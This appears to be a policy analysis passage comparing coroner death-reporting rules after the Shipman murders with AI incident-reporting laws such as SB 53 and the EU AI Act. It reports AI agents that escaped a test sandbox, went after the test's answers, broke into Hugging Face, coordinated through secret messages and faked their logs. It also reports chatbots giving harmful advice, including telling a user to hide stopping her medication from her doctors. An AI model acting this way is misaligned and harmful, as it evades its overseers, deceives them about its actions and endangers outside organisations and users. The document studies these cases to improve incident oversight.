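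Placing the duty on one profession makes it harder for people to leave reporting to somebody else. Suppose a woman dies after four doctors treated her, and all four suspect that a drug contributed. The draft guidance expects them to agree on who will notify the coroner. If they haven't agreed, each should make reasonable attempts to find out whether anyone has sent a notification. A doctor who only suspects that the coroner already knows should check with the coroner's office. If the duty fell on everyone who knew about the death, including porters and visitors, those people could hardly coordinate like this. A coroner who heard about the death months later would also have nobody in particular to ask why no report had arrived.

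Members of a single profession can also all learn the same rules. The Chief Coroner noted in 2019 that doctors' reporting had varied between coroners' areas, and that some coroners had written their own local guides. He told them to withdraw the guides so that every doctor would work from the same list.

But a duty on a profession can still fall to its least experienced members. The Royal College of Pathologists pointed out that junior doctors complete most certificates of the cause of death, and it wanted the most senior doctor in the team to make the report. AI companies have a similar problem, because the law puts the duty on the company, but the decision may depend on whether an engineer on a night shift thinks an odd log entry is serious enough to wake someone.

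The disadvantage of requiring only doctors to report is that other people may also notice reasons to report a death. A nurse who thinks a patient received too much morphine can ring the coroner, but the Regulations do not require her to.

### The doctor who certified his own murders

The registrar had no stake in a death, since he had not treated the person and nobody would blame him. He also knew little about the case beyond the certificate and what the family told him. The doctor who treated the patient knows much more but may have a reason to keep quiet, such as a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis.

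Harold Shipman, a GP in Greater Manchester, had a reason not to report deaths to the coroner because he was murdering his patients. The Shipman Inquiry's *Death Certification and the Investigation of Deaths by Coroners* (2003) reports that he killed at least 215 of them over 24 years, and that the systems for registering deaths, authorising cremations and informing coroners neither deterred nor detected him. The Inquiry's chair, Dame Janet Smith, eventually put the total at about 250, according to the Health Foundation, a charity.

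One weakness Smith identified was that a single doctor could certify a death, so Shipman could kill a patient and then write a natural cause on the certificate. Nothing on the registrars' list would normally apply, because a doctor had attended the patient and seen them recently, the certificate was in order, and the cause appeared to be known. The registrar had no reason to believe the death was unnatural unless a relative said something alarming. The coroner knew only about deaths that somebody reported, and doctors had no statutory duty to report any.

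Relatives often had useful information. A daughter might have known that her mother was gardening on the morning she died and had never complained about her heart. But the Inquiry found that relatives had little involvement in certifying or investigating a death, and that the procedures failed to draw on what families knew.

A second signature did not stop Shipman either. Each cremation required a confirmatory certificate from another doctor and authorisation from a medical referee. The Inquiry examined the conduct of both groups in detail because they had handled many of these forms without raising the alarm.

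The registrars' list also dealt with deaths one at a time. None of its six circumstances concerned how many deaths a doctor had certified, so a registrar who noticed an unusual number would still have had to find something wrong with a particular death. The Inquiry considered whether the local registrars should have noticed how often Shipman's name came up. A neighbouring GP, Linda Reynolds, did notice, and told the coroner in March 1998. The police investigated but found nothing, and Shipman killed again before his arrest that September.

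Her warning shows that a report achieves little if the investigation that follows is poor. The death of Renate Overton, another of Shipman's victims, shows this too. It was reported to the coroner at the time, but after a post-mortem the coroner decided that no inquest was necessary.

### What the Inquiry wanted and what changed

*The Shipman Inquiry third report* recommended a new national Coroner Service with medical and judicial coroners and trained investigators, according to the government's summary. Every death would go to the coroner's office for certification, so a doctor could no longer keep a death from the coroner by choosing not to refer it.

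Two other recommendations spread the responsibility more widely. Under the first, whoever confirmed a death, who might be a nurse or paramedic, would record the circumstances on a form, giving officials an account to compare with the certifying doctor's. Under the second, any "qualified" or "responsible" person would have a statutory duty to report concerns that a death involved crime, malpractice or neglect. This duty would probably have required the nurse with doubts about the morphine to report them.

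Some people urged the Inquiry not to rebuild the whole system because of one murderer. Smith replied that nobody could know whether Shipman was unique, because other killings by doctors might have gone undetected. She also found that the system worked poorly for ordinary purposes, that standards varied across the country, and that bereaved families received too little attention.

Reform took about twenty years. At one point the government deferred it indefinitely, according to the BBC's *Death certificate overhaul 'deferred indefinitely'*. Tom Luce, who had led a separate review of coroners and death certification, told the BBC that about seven million deaths had by then gone through a system "known for at least a dozen years to be unsafe". The Detail's *Shipman judge calls for lessons to finally be learned from Hyponatraemia Inquiry* reports that three later inquiries into healthcare failures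 also called for medical examiners. A non-statutory scheme began in NHS hospitals in April 2019, and the statutory system began on 9 September 2024.

The new system is narrower than the Inquiry's plan, since most deaths still go only to a medical examiner, not a coroner's office. But the independent check is now made by someone with extensive medical knowledge, whereas the registrar who used to make it had little. Shipman would have had to satisfy a senior colleague who could read the records and hear from the family. He might still have succeeded by falsifying the records, but doing so repeatedly would have been riskier.

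The statutory medical examiner system is only about two years old, and the number of referrals is a poor measure of its success. Referrals could fall because examiners resolve cases that doctors used to send to the coroner out of unnecessary worry, or because examiners accept explanations they should have questioned. A more informative measure would be how often examiners change a proposed cause of death or refer a death that the treating doctor wanted to certify.

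### Who knows what about an AI failure

Like the treating doctor, an AI developer holds the best evidence and may be responsible for the harm, but it has no equivalent of the medical examiner to satisfy.

A developer may not have looked at the evidence it holds. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A law that requires developers to report what they know could therefore miss much of what is in their logs.

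In another case, the company did review the user's activity. An 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure*, writes that OpenAI's automated review system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for scenarios of gun violence, and that roughly a dozen employees knew. According to the Canadian news channel CP24 (2026), some of the posts alarmed staff, but the company decided not to contact the police. OpenAI banned the account, and the shooter opened another.

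Law360 Canada's *OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge tragedy* explains that Canada's AI rules did not require a report, and that OpenAI applied its own threshold for going to the police. OpenAI has since promised to strengthen its procedures. The laws on AI incidents would not necessarily have helped, because the warning concerned a dangerous user and not a malfunction. If companies had to report every violent fantasy to the police, they would also report many people who were writing fiction. Still, OpenAI had the evidence, set the threshold and decided whether the case met it, and no outsider was in a position to challenge its decision.

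Deployers and victims, by contrast, may see the harm without knowing that an AI system was involved. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports on a case in which Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If they are true, her doctors could have known that she had stopped taking the drug without suspecting that a chatbot had advised it.

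### How the laws divide the duty

The EU AI Act puts the main reporting duty on the provider, but deployers have duties too. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider's deadline under Article 73 can also run from the day the deployer became aware of the incident, "where applicable".

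Suppose an employer realises on 1 June that its screening software has been unlawfully rejecting older applicants, but tells the provider only on 12 June. If the 15 days started when the employer found out, the provider has four days left. This gives providers a good reason to require customers, by contract, to report such problems quickly. It could also be unfair to a provider whose customer says nothing for three weeks. The Article does not explain when the deployer's knowledge counts.

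The three American state laws require only the developer to report. In the earlier example of the cancelled insulin orders, the pharmacy chain was the first to notice. If patients had died, the chain could have used California's public channel, but SB 53 would not have required it to tell the state or the developer. The American approach is simpler and makes clear who must report. But a developer cannot report a harm it has never heard of, and the organisation most likely to hear of it first has no duty to pass it on.

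Requiring every deployer to report directly to the state would probably go too far. A dentist who uses a chatbot to write appointment reminders is a deployer, and is unlikely to know what "loss of control" means. A duty to inform the developer, as in the EU, would be easier for the dentist to meet. The case for requiring a report to the authorities as well is stronger for deployers in places such as hospitals and power stations, where failures can kill people, because otherwise the developer can choose not to pass on bad news.

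### Where reports come from in other industries

In the American industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, one group often supplies most of the reports and others fill in what it misses. They cite an estimate that device manufacturers that are legally required to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. This suggests that a mandate on companies can produce many reports. The estimate doesn't show that manufacturers know about 90% of the problems, since the database doesn't include harms that nobody reports.

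Data on collisions between aircraft and wildlife come closer to answering that question, because a study estimated that about 91% of these collisions are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports arrive through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff send 7% of all reports and add information to another 7% that someone else sent first. In a study of an emergency room, staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also helped identify some.

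AI developers are unlikely to match the reporting rate for aircraft bird strikes. A pilot who hits a goose usually knows it, and the damage is on the plane, but someone refused a loan may never learn that software made the decision.

Pesticides may be a better comparison, because they can harm people who never bought them. Wei and Heim describe a large network that includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments. People contact a poison centre because they want help, so officials can learn about a problem without relying on anyone's sense of duty. AI has no obvious equivalent, although a service that helped people challenge automated decisions or recover from AI-enabled fraud might collect similar information.

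With so many possible reporters, somebody has to direct the reports to the right place. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point, the National Response Center, which passes reports of environmental damage to one agency and reports of railway accidents to another, so callers do not have to know which agency is responsible. An AI incident line could work the same way, and would suit members of the public much better than a channel where they have to explain why an event meets a statutory definition.

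These examples support requiring the party with the best information to report, and giving everyone else an easy way to report voluntarily. The coroner rules have the same arrangement. Under them, the registrar also dealt with every death, whether or not anyone had reported it to the coroner.

### What could play the registrar's part

Harm from AI passes through no office like the registrar's, although several organisations could do part of the registrar's job.

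Independent auditors are the most like medical examiners, because they have the technical knowledge to question a developer's explanation. An auditor who checked a sample of unreported events would have to choose it from the company's raw records, because a check that relies on the company's own account is worth little. Unlike a medical examiner, an auditor would see only some of the cases. A company that chooses and pays its auditor could also look for a lenient one, so it would be safer for the regulator to appoint the auditor.

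Hospitals see many of the people AI systems injure, and usually have no reason to protect the developer. But a hospital that uses AI to treat patients is a deployer, and may be partly to blame. Hospitals also don't always investigate their own failures well. DAC Beachcroft's *Prevention of future deaths reports in inquests* (2026), an annual review by a law firm, looked at 142 reports that coroners sent about acute hospital care in 2025. In 35 of them, coroners raised concerns about how the hospital had investigated an incident. In several cases the hospital had not recognised that there was anything to investigate. Coroners raised concerns about poor records in 23 reports, some of which may be among the 35.

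Hospitals are therefore useful sources of reports, but they may not reliably judge which failures involved AI. *AI in healthcare and implications for inquests*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, advises healthcare organisations to keep usage logs, version histories and audit trails for their AI systems. If they do, an outside investigator could at least find out later what the software recommended and which version was running.

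Companies harmed by somebody else's AI system can report without waiting for the developer to admit anything. Hugging Face was in this position after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. But the victim of a break-in may not be able to tell whether the intruder was a person or a model, and may not want its customers to find out about the break-in. Existing reporting duties partly address these problems. DORA requires banks to report major outages whatever the cause, so a serious AI failure at a bank would probably reach a regulator even if the AI developer said nothing.

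### Coroners as a check on AI

Coroners already investigate some deaths in which AI may have played a part. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the inquest will examine how AI factored into the events. In England, an inquest in Winchester heard that Luca Cella Walker, who was 16, had asked ChatGPT about suicide hours before he died in May 2025, according to the news report carried in Patient Safety Learning's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT for 'most successful' way to take his life*.

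The OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in its automated incident monitor, is dated to the press coverage of that inquest, almost eleven months after the death. The monitor collects incidents from news stories, so it picked up this one because of the inquest. No AI reporting rule had brought the case to light. Luca's death would have gone to the coroner even if nobody had known about ChatGPT, and the investigation then made the chatbot's part public.

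In England and Wales, if a coroner's investigation reveals a risk of future deaths and the coroner thinks somebody should act, the coroner must send a report to a person or organisation with the power to do so. The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. An AI developer that received a report would have to say what it had done or planned to do, or explain why it proposed to do nothing.

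Prevention reports that name an AI system are hard to find. The coroner at the Winchester inquest voiced concern about AI but felt unable to act on it. Another coroner might have decided differently, since the judiciary's guidance for coroners, *Chapter 16*, accepts that two coroners can reasonably disagree about whether the same facts call for action.

Evidence held by a foreign company can also be hard to obtain. *Leo Barber* (Gritt, 2025), a prevention report by an assistant coroner, concerns the suicide of a 16-year-old who had used an online forum where people discussed suicide. The coroner tried to obtain evidence of the boy's online activity from Google through Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Google provided nothing, saying that an American company held the data and that American law prohibited it from complying. The police could examine the boy's accounts only because his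 parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords.

Many AI developers are American too, so a coroner who wants a chatbot's records could face the same obstacle. If the family can't unlock the phone, the coroner may never learn that there was a conversation. This is a good argument for requiring developers to preserve records after a death and give them to foreign investigators. That would take an agreement between governments as well as a reporting law.

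The replies to prevention reports also get little scrutiny. Community Living's *Reducing risks of further deaths* says that coroners issued 569 reports in 2023 and that nobody is responsible for checking whether recipients have kept their promises. The Chief Coroner publishes a list of those who fail to reply on time, but a developer under similar rules could reply within the 56-day limit and change nothing.

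Coroners are the best existing check on fatal AI failures because they are independent and receive reports of deaths whose causes are still unknown. But they deal only with deaths, so they would never hear about stolen model weights, unlawful loan refusals or a chemical plant that nearly exploded.

Adding a question about AI to forms that people already have to fill in would be an inexpensive improvement. A doctor who notifies a coroner must give the dead person's occupation, if known, which can help connect a lung disease with a job that ended decades ago. Hospital incident forms and data breach reports could similarly ask whether an AI system was involved, and allow "don't know" as an answer. The answers would often be wrong at first, but a regulator could look for clusters and investigate them. The question would only cover incidents that already have to be reported for other reasons.

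### Protecting employees who report

Some failures will be known only to the developer's staff. If managers decide not to report one, an employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities. A dangerous doctor's colleagues were in the same position, and the Shipman Inquiry proposed requiring them to speak up. AI laws have mostly tried to protect employees who choose to report instead of requiring them to do so.

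SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect only staff who work on safety risks, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. This leaves out others who could easily come across a problem, such as a customer support worker who might read the same frightening complaint many times before anyone on the safety team sees it. Her report seems to deserve as much protection as a safety engineer's, although other employment laws may help her.

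Formal protection may not be enough to get people to report. Wei and Heim cite research in which a main reason individuals did not report was fear of being identified and then facing reprisals or damage to their reputation. The fear persists even when reports are anonymous, perhaps because colleagues can often guess who wrote one, for example when only five people worked on a model. Anonymous reports are also harder to investigate, because officials may have nobody to ask for more details.

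Requiring the company to report can make this worse. Wei and Heim note that people also hesitate to use their employer's internal system if the law requires the employer to pass reports to the government with names attached. An engineer who would otherwise tell her manager about a mistake might keep quiet if her name could end up in a government file. The law could avoid this by requiring the company to identify itself but not the employee who first raised the problem.

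It also matters who receives the reports. Aviation staff can report to NASA instead of their regulator, the FAA, which runs some reporting schemes jointly with trade unions. Wei and Heim point out that unions hardly exist in the AI industry. They also warn that a regulator may not want to invite reports that make it look bad. An employee who believes a regulator ignored an earlier warning would need another body to report to.

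Lawmakers could go further and require every employee to report. The Shipman Inquiry wanted such a duty for people with relevant qualifications or responsibilities. A junior engineer could then tell an angry manager that she had no choice. But in a company with 5,000 employees, many could not tell a serious failure from a normal one, and everyone could assume that a colleague had already reported it. It seems better to make the company name a senior person who must decide whether to report and record the reasons, while protecting any employee who goes to the authorities in good faith. If an inspector later finds an incident that the company should have reported, the record will show who decided against it.

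## Whether fixed lists miss new kinds of failure

A manager deciding whether to report an incident will start with the law's list of reportable events. In July 2026, OpenAI staff were dealing with an incident that most people would call serious, but according to the state of California, it was not on the list.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from its own agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more powerful, unreleased model. They had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and gone looking for the test's answers.

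Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Mission Local reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, later found that the agents had been leaving each other secret messages on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 of them joined the attack.

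Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. Hugging Face also announced the incident first, although under SB 53 only the developer has a duty to report.

### Applying California's four categories

Arnold and Llerena checked the intrusion against SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident and quickly ruled out the three that require someone to have been harmed.

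- *Interference with a model's weights.* This category requires a death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so it doesn't matter what happened to the weights.
- *Harm from a catastrophic risk.* An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the kinds of conduct that the definition names, but this one injured nobody and did limited financial harm.
- *Loss of control.* OpenAI had tried to keep the models off the internet, and they ended up on another company's servers. That is arguably a loss of control, but this category also requires a death or bodily injury.

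That leaves deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements, all of which an incident must meet.

One element requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers after getting around its restrictions. That could be read as deception, or as using every means available to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes this element much easier to meet.

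The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes SB 53 to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading is closer to the statute. As far as they know, OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking on a set task in a controlled environment, not an attack on a real company. This distinction can be fine. In an earlier case described by KQED, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a sealed-off computer system and send a message. Mythos did so, then also found a way to the wider internet. The exclusion would plainly cover any deception in the escape the researcher asked for, but perhaps not any deception in what Mythos did afterwards.

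Finally, the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest element to satisfy. Autonomous hacking makes a model's actions potentially more serious, but so do most improvements in capability, and a break-in with limited losses is far less serious than mass casualties. The agents arguably did two of the things the definition of catastrophic risk names, since they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision. But the definition also depends on how many people such conduct could hurt or how much damage it could do, and the intrusion provides little evidence about that.

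Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is far from clear whether the law covers the intrusion. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services was more definite, telling the Assembly hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR had not yet published its findings about the faked logs, so there was less public evidence on deception than there was two weeks later. A rule that depends on whether a model deceived its developer may require weeks of investigation before anyone can apply it.

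SB 53's drafters had nevertheless foreseen this kind of event. Their definitions mention unsupervised cyberattacks, loss of control and deception. The intrusion fell outside the list mostly because of the amount of harm required. A closed list would probably have covered it if the item on loss of control did not require a death or an injury, but a residual entry for "any other event that causes death or injury" would not have covered it.

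### Other incidents and California's response

The day before OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the one in Germany. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, also mentions agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

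On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get around another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

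That definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion well but several of the year's other incidents badly. Agents can hijack a website without touching anything confidential. An open-source project publishes its code, so malicious code could do a lot of damage there without exposing a secret. The model that posted to GitHub may not have bypassed anyone's security except OpenAI's. If California had added OpenAI's wording to a closed list, the list would have covered the summer's best-known failure but perhaps not the next one.

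OpenAI's motives also drew criticism. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals, though he added that the protections might still be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection applies mainly to the monitoring and security that OpenAI proposed, which require staff and computing power. A longer list of reportable events would cost a small developer much less, because SB 53 requires only a short statement about each one.

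On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Newsom wants the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and to cover those that large developers had recently reported. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) points out that other items in the order, such as an emergency "kill switch", resemble parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024.

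CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that California's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. A subpoena can produce far more detail than an incident report, but officials have to know about an incident before they can subpoena anyone about it.

The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and let it order the shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). By then the governor's office was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

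None of this has changed the law yet. Newsom leaves office in January. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported in late November that he was ready to act but still needed legislative leaders to agree to a special session. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation once in office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

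OpenAI did notify the authorities in the European Union, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, which lets European authorities share information with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn from European authorities about a failure in San Francisco.

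### A stress test with ten incidents

The Hugging Face intrusion is only one case. Gomez and colleagues used ten documented incidents to test criteria they had designed for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They assessed SB 53 and the AI Act by reading the text, not by applying them to the incidents, so the test results are only indirect evidence about those statutes.

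The framework has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Do existing rules put the incident out of scope, as they may for military uses?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the incident goes straight to the top level, whether or not anyone has been hurt.
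4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has one country suffered permanent damage that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems or countries share?

Each incident can have one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries should coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The ten incidents had the following outcomes.

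- *Escalated (five):* state-sponsored hackers using Claude for espionage; a flood of sexualised images that users of the chatbot Grok made of people without their consent; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign using AI-generated news; and a network of websites that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data.
- *Alert (two):* an exposed database at a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
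- *Discarded (three):* an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets; and OpenAI's failure to alert the authorities about a violent user who later carried out a school shooting.

The ricin plot is the most instructive case for comparing these criteria with the coroner's list. Nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI, and the accused already knew some toxicology, so the opening question alone excluded a potentially very serious case. A doctor faced with a death of unknown cause would have to refer it. Gomez and colleagues criticise other frameworks for their omissions, but their own has no unknown-cause trigger either.

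Two of the five escalations are also less certain. An incident that does not qualify for immediate escalation has to reach level 4 on a five-level severity scale. Gomez and colleagues report that the Grok images and the psychological harm reached level 4 once they had grouped the individual cases, but that neither reached it in any single category of harm when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. The scale did not cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity well, and it had no way to add up moderate scores in several categories. They acknowledge that other assessors might have made different judgements.

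### Four design patterns that cause misses

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of present rules that they expect to leave serious incidents undetected.

*Waiting for harm.* A developer can see that a model has explained how to make a weapon, or that somebody has copied its weights, but it usually cannot see any harm that follows, because that happens outside its systems. A rule that requires confirmed harm therefore depends on something the developer is badly placed to know. Gomez and colleagues quote the definition from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which is slightly broader than the one that governs reports. Both definitions cover stolen weights only if the theft has caused harm.

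Judging each incident alone can miss harm that comes from volume. At the peak, people were using Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so none would trigger a report on its own under a high threshold. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident" and doesn't provide for adding incidents together.

Nobody can test the European threshold on fundamental rights in practice, because a developer would have to find every relevant legal obligation, decide what counts as a breach of each, and work out what a breach would look like in its own data. SB 53's numbers are much easier to apply, but they leave out a wide range of smaller harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a data breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 users, which could fall short of both 50 casualties and $1 billion.

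Some harms affect a large population all the time, with no beginning or end to mark an event, so the same paper proposes monitoring their rate.

These patterns describe well how a list can go wrong, but adding a residual entry would not fix most of them. The problem in each case is how much harm the law requires for a report, how it groups incidents, or whether anyone can measure its criteria. The closest example of a new kind of failure in the stress test is the severity scale, whose designers had not adequately accounted for psychological harm.

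The choice of incidents limits the test too. All ten were already publicly known, so the exercise could not include a failure that nobody had noticed. It also assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. The criteria would probably have escalated that intrusion immediately as a loss of control, under a fixed item that requires no harm. That item works much like the list of diseases that countries must always report to the World Health Organization.

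### Disclosure without a duty

Defenders of a short list can point out that the public learned about the intrusion anyway. Hugging Face announced it, OpenAI admitted responsibility within five days, and outside investigators published a report before the end of August. The public would have learned less from a report under SB 53, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. On this view, voluntary disclosure worked better than the legal duty would have.

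That point is reasonable for this incident, but Hugging Face's announcement may have left OpenAI with little choice. Events with no victim willing to speak can take longer to emerge. For example, OpenAI had not disclosed the German website incident when Reuters reported it about four months later. GovAI notes that people learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and announcements by AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators. KQED asks how often models have escaped at companies that decided not to mention it, which nobody in California's government can answer.

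Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what to disclose. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how effective the relevant safeguards were or how well the company had responded. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet, which gives other companies a reason to disclose less.

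High thresholds also make it harder to check whether companies are complying with a list. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An agency that receives no reports cannot tell whether nothing reportable has happened or companies are failing to report it. With a lower threshold, officials would expect at least a few reports a year from each large developer and could ask questions if none came.

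### Amending the list

Legislators can amend a fixed list. California's governor ordered a review of the definition about nine weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, which is quick for a government. An amendment also has advantages over an open-ended entry, because legislators can base the wording on a real case and companies then know exactly what to report.

Singer and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify*, give a broader reason for starting small. Acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave people exposed, so SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. That purpose is sensible, but it makes the high thresholds harder to defend, because lawmakers will learn little about new risks if companies have to report only after somebody dies. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

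Amending a list also takes time. Even if the new governor signs a bill soon after he takes office, at least six months will have passed since Hugging Face's announcement, and companies will not have had to report any similar event in that time. New York and Illinois would have to make their own changes. Unless their legislators act before the new laws take effect in January, both states will start with a list that would probably not have covered the best-known AI incident of 2026.

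A deeper problem with relying on amendments is that lawmakers can only add failures they have heard of. They heard of this one because the victim was a well-known company that chose to publish. If a new kind of failure happens inside a developer and is never disclosed, nobody will propose adding it to the list. A closed list therefore depends on voluntary disclosure, especially of the strangest incidents, which may be the ones a company least wants to explain.

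### Three reasons for a miss

A reporting rule can miss an incident because the rule doesn't list that kind of event, the event did too little harm to qualify, or nobody recognised it. These problems need different remedies, and open-ended wording fully solves only the first.

SB 53 does not list the suicide of a chatbot user, because none of its four categories describes harm that a model does by talking to one person. A catch-all entry for other deaths to which a model contributed would cover it.

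The Hugging Face intrusion did too little harm to meet the reporting threshold. Open wording helps with such an event only if the open entry has a lower harm threshold than the rest of the list, or none. Lawmakers can get the same result by removing the harm requirement from existing entries. Arnold and Llerena would do this for at least model theft and loss of control, and GovAI recommends that developers report near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. If the aim is to catch the next event like the one in July, removing the harm requirement matters more than adding an open entry.

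Neither change helps if nobody recognises the event. Coroner rules have always had this weakness, even though they are open-ended. Harold Shipman's murders were unnatural deaths by any definition, but most went unreported because he wrote natural causes on the death certificates.

Deaths from infected blood show how the same thing could happen with an honest doctor. In the 1970s and 1980s, Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients blood or blood products that carried HIV or hepatitis C. According to a chronology by the Infected Blood Inquiry, the public inquiry into the disaster, the registration rules of 1968 required a report to the coroner if the doctor had last attended the patient more than 14 days before the death. Somebody who had been ill for years with a damaged liver would often have seen a doctor within those 14 days, so this rule would not have required a report.

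Suppose a woman had a blood transfusion in 1970 and died of cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, in 1988. Her doctor had seen her the week before and wrote "cirrhosis" on the certificate. By then the registrars' list had two open-ended entries, one for unnatural deaths and one for deaths whose cause appeared to be unknown. Neither would have brought her death to the coroner, because the registrar would have seen a known cause and a natural disease. Scientists did not identify the hepatitis C virus until 1989, so the doctor could not have tested her for it and might never have asked about a transfusion 18 years earlier. If the doctor had connected her illness with the transfusion, the word "unnatural" was broad enough to justify a referral. This example cannot show how many such deaths the rules missed, because that depended on how often doctors made the connection.

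A doctor who suspects that a transfusion contributed to a death must refer the death to the coroner, because the current list names medical treatment. That wording is clearer, but it only helps if someone considers the transfusion as a possible cause.

The unknown-cause trigger helps with part of this problem, because it covers cases where people see that something is wrong and admit that they cannot explain it, as with the GP whose patient went to bed well and died in the night. It doesn't help when people accept a plausible but wrong explanation, and many AI failures have one. A hospital might blame a bad month on short staffing, or a rejected applicant might assume that somebody else was better qualified.

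Sometimes the developer does not have the evidence. Investigators uncovered the Russian campaigns in the stress test through national intelligence work, journalism and independent audits of the media. Gomez and colleagues conclude that developers would not have detected the pattern even if they had shared all their data with one another. In such a case, a developer could comply fully with the broadest reporting duty without reporting anything.

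Better records would do more to help identify unrecognised failures than better-worded triggers. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data frontier developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, but days passed before OpenAI traced the agents to its own test. With a reliable way to trace the agents, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI during the attack.

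## How the wording changes what gets reported

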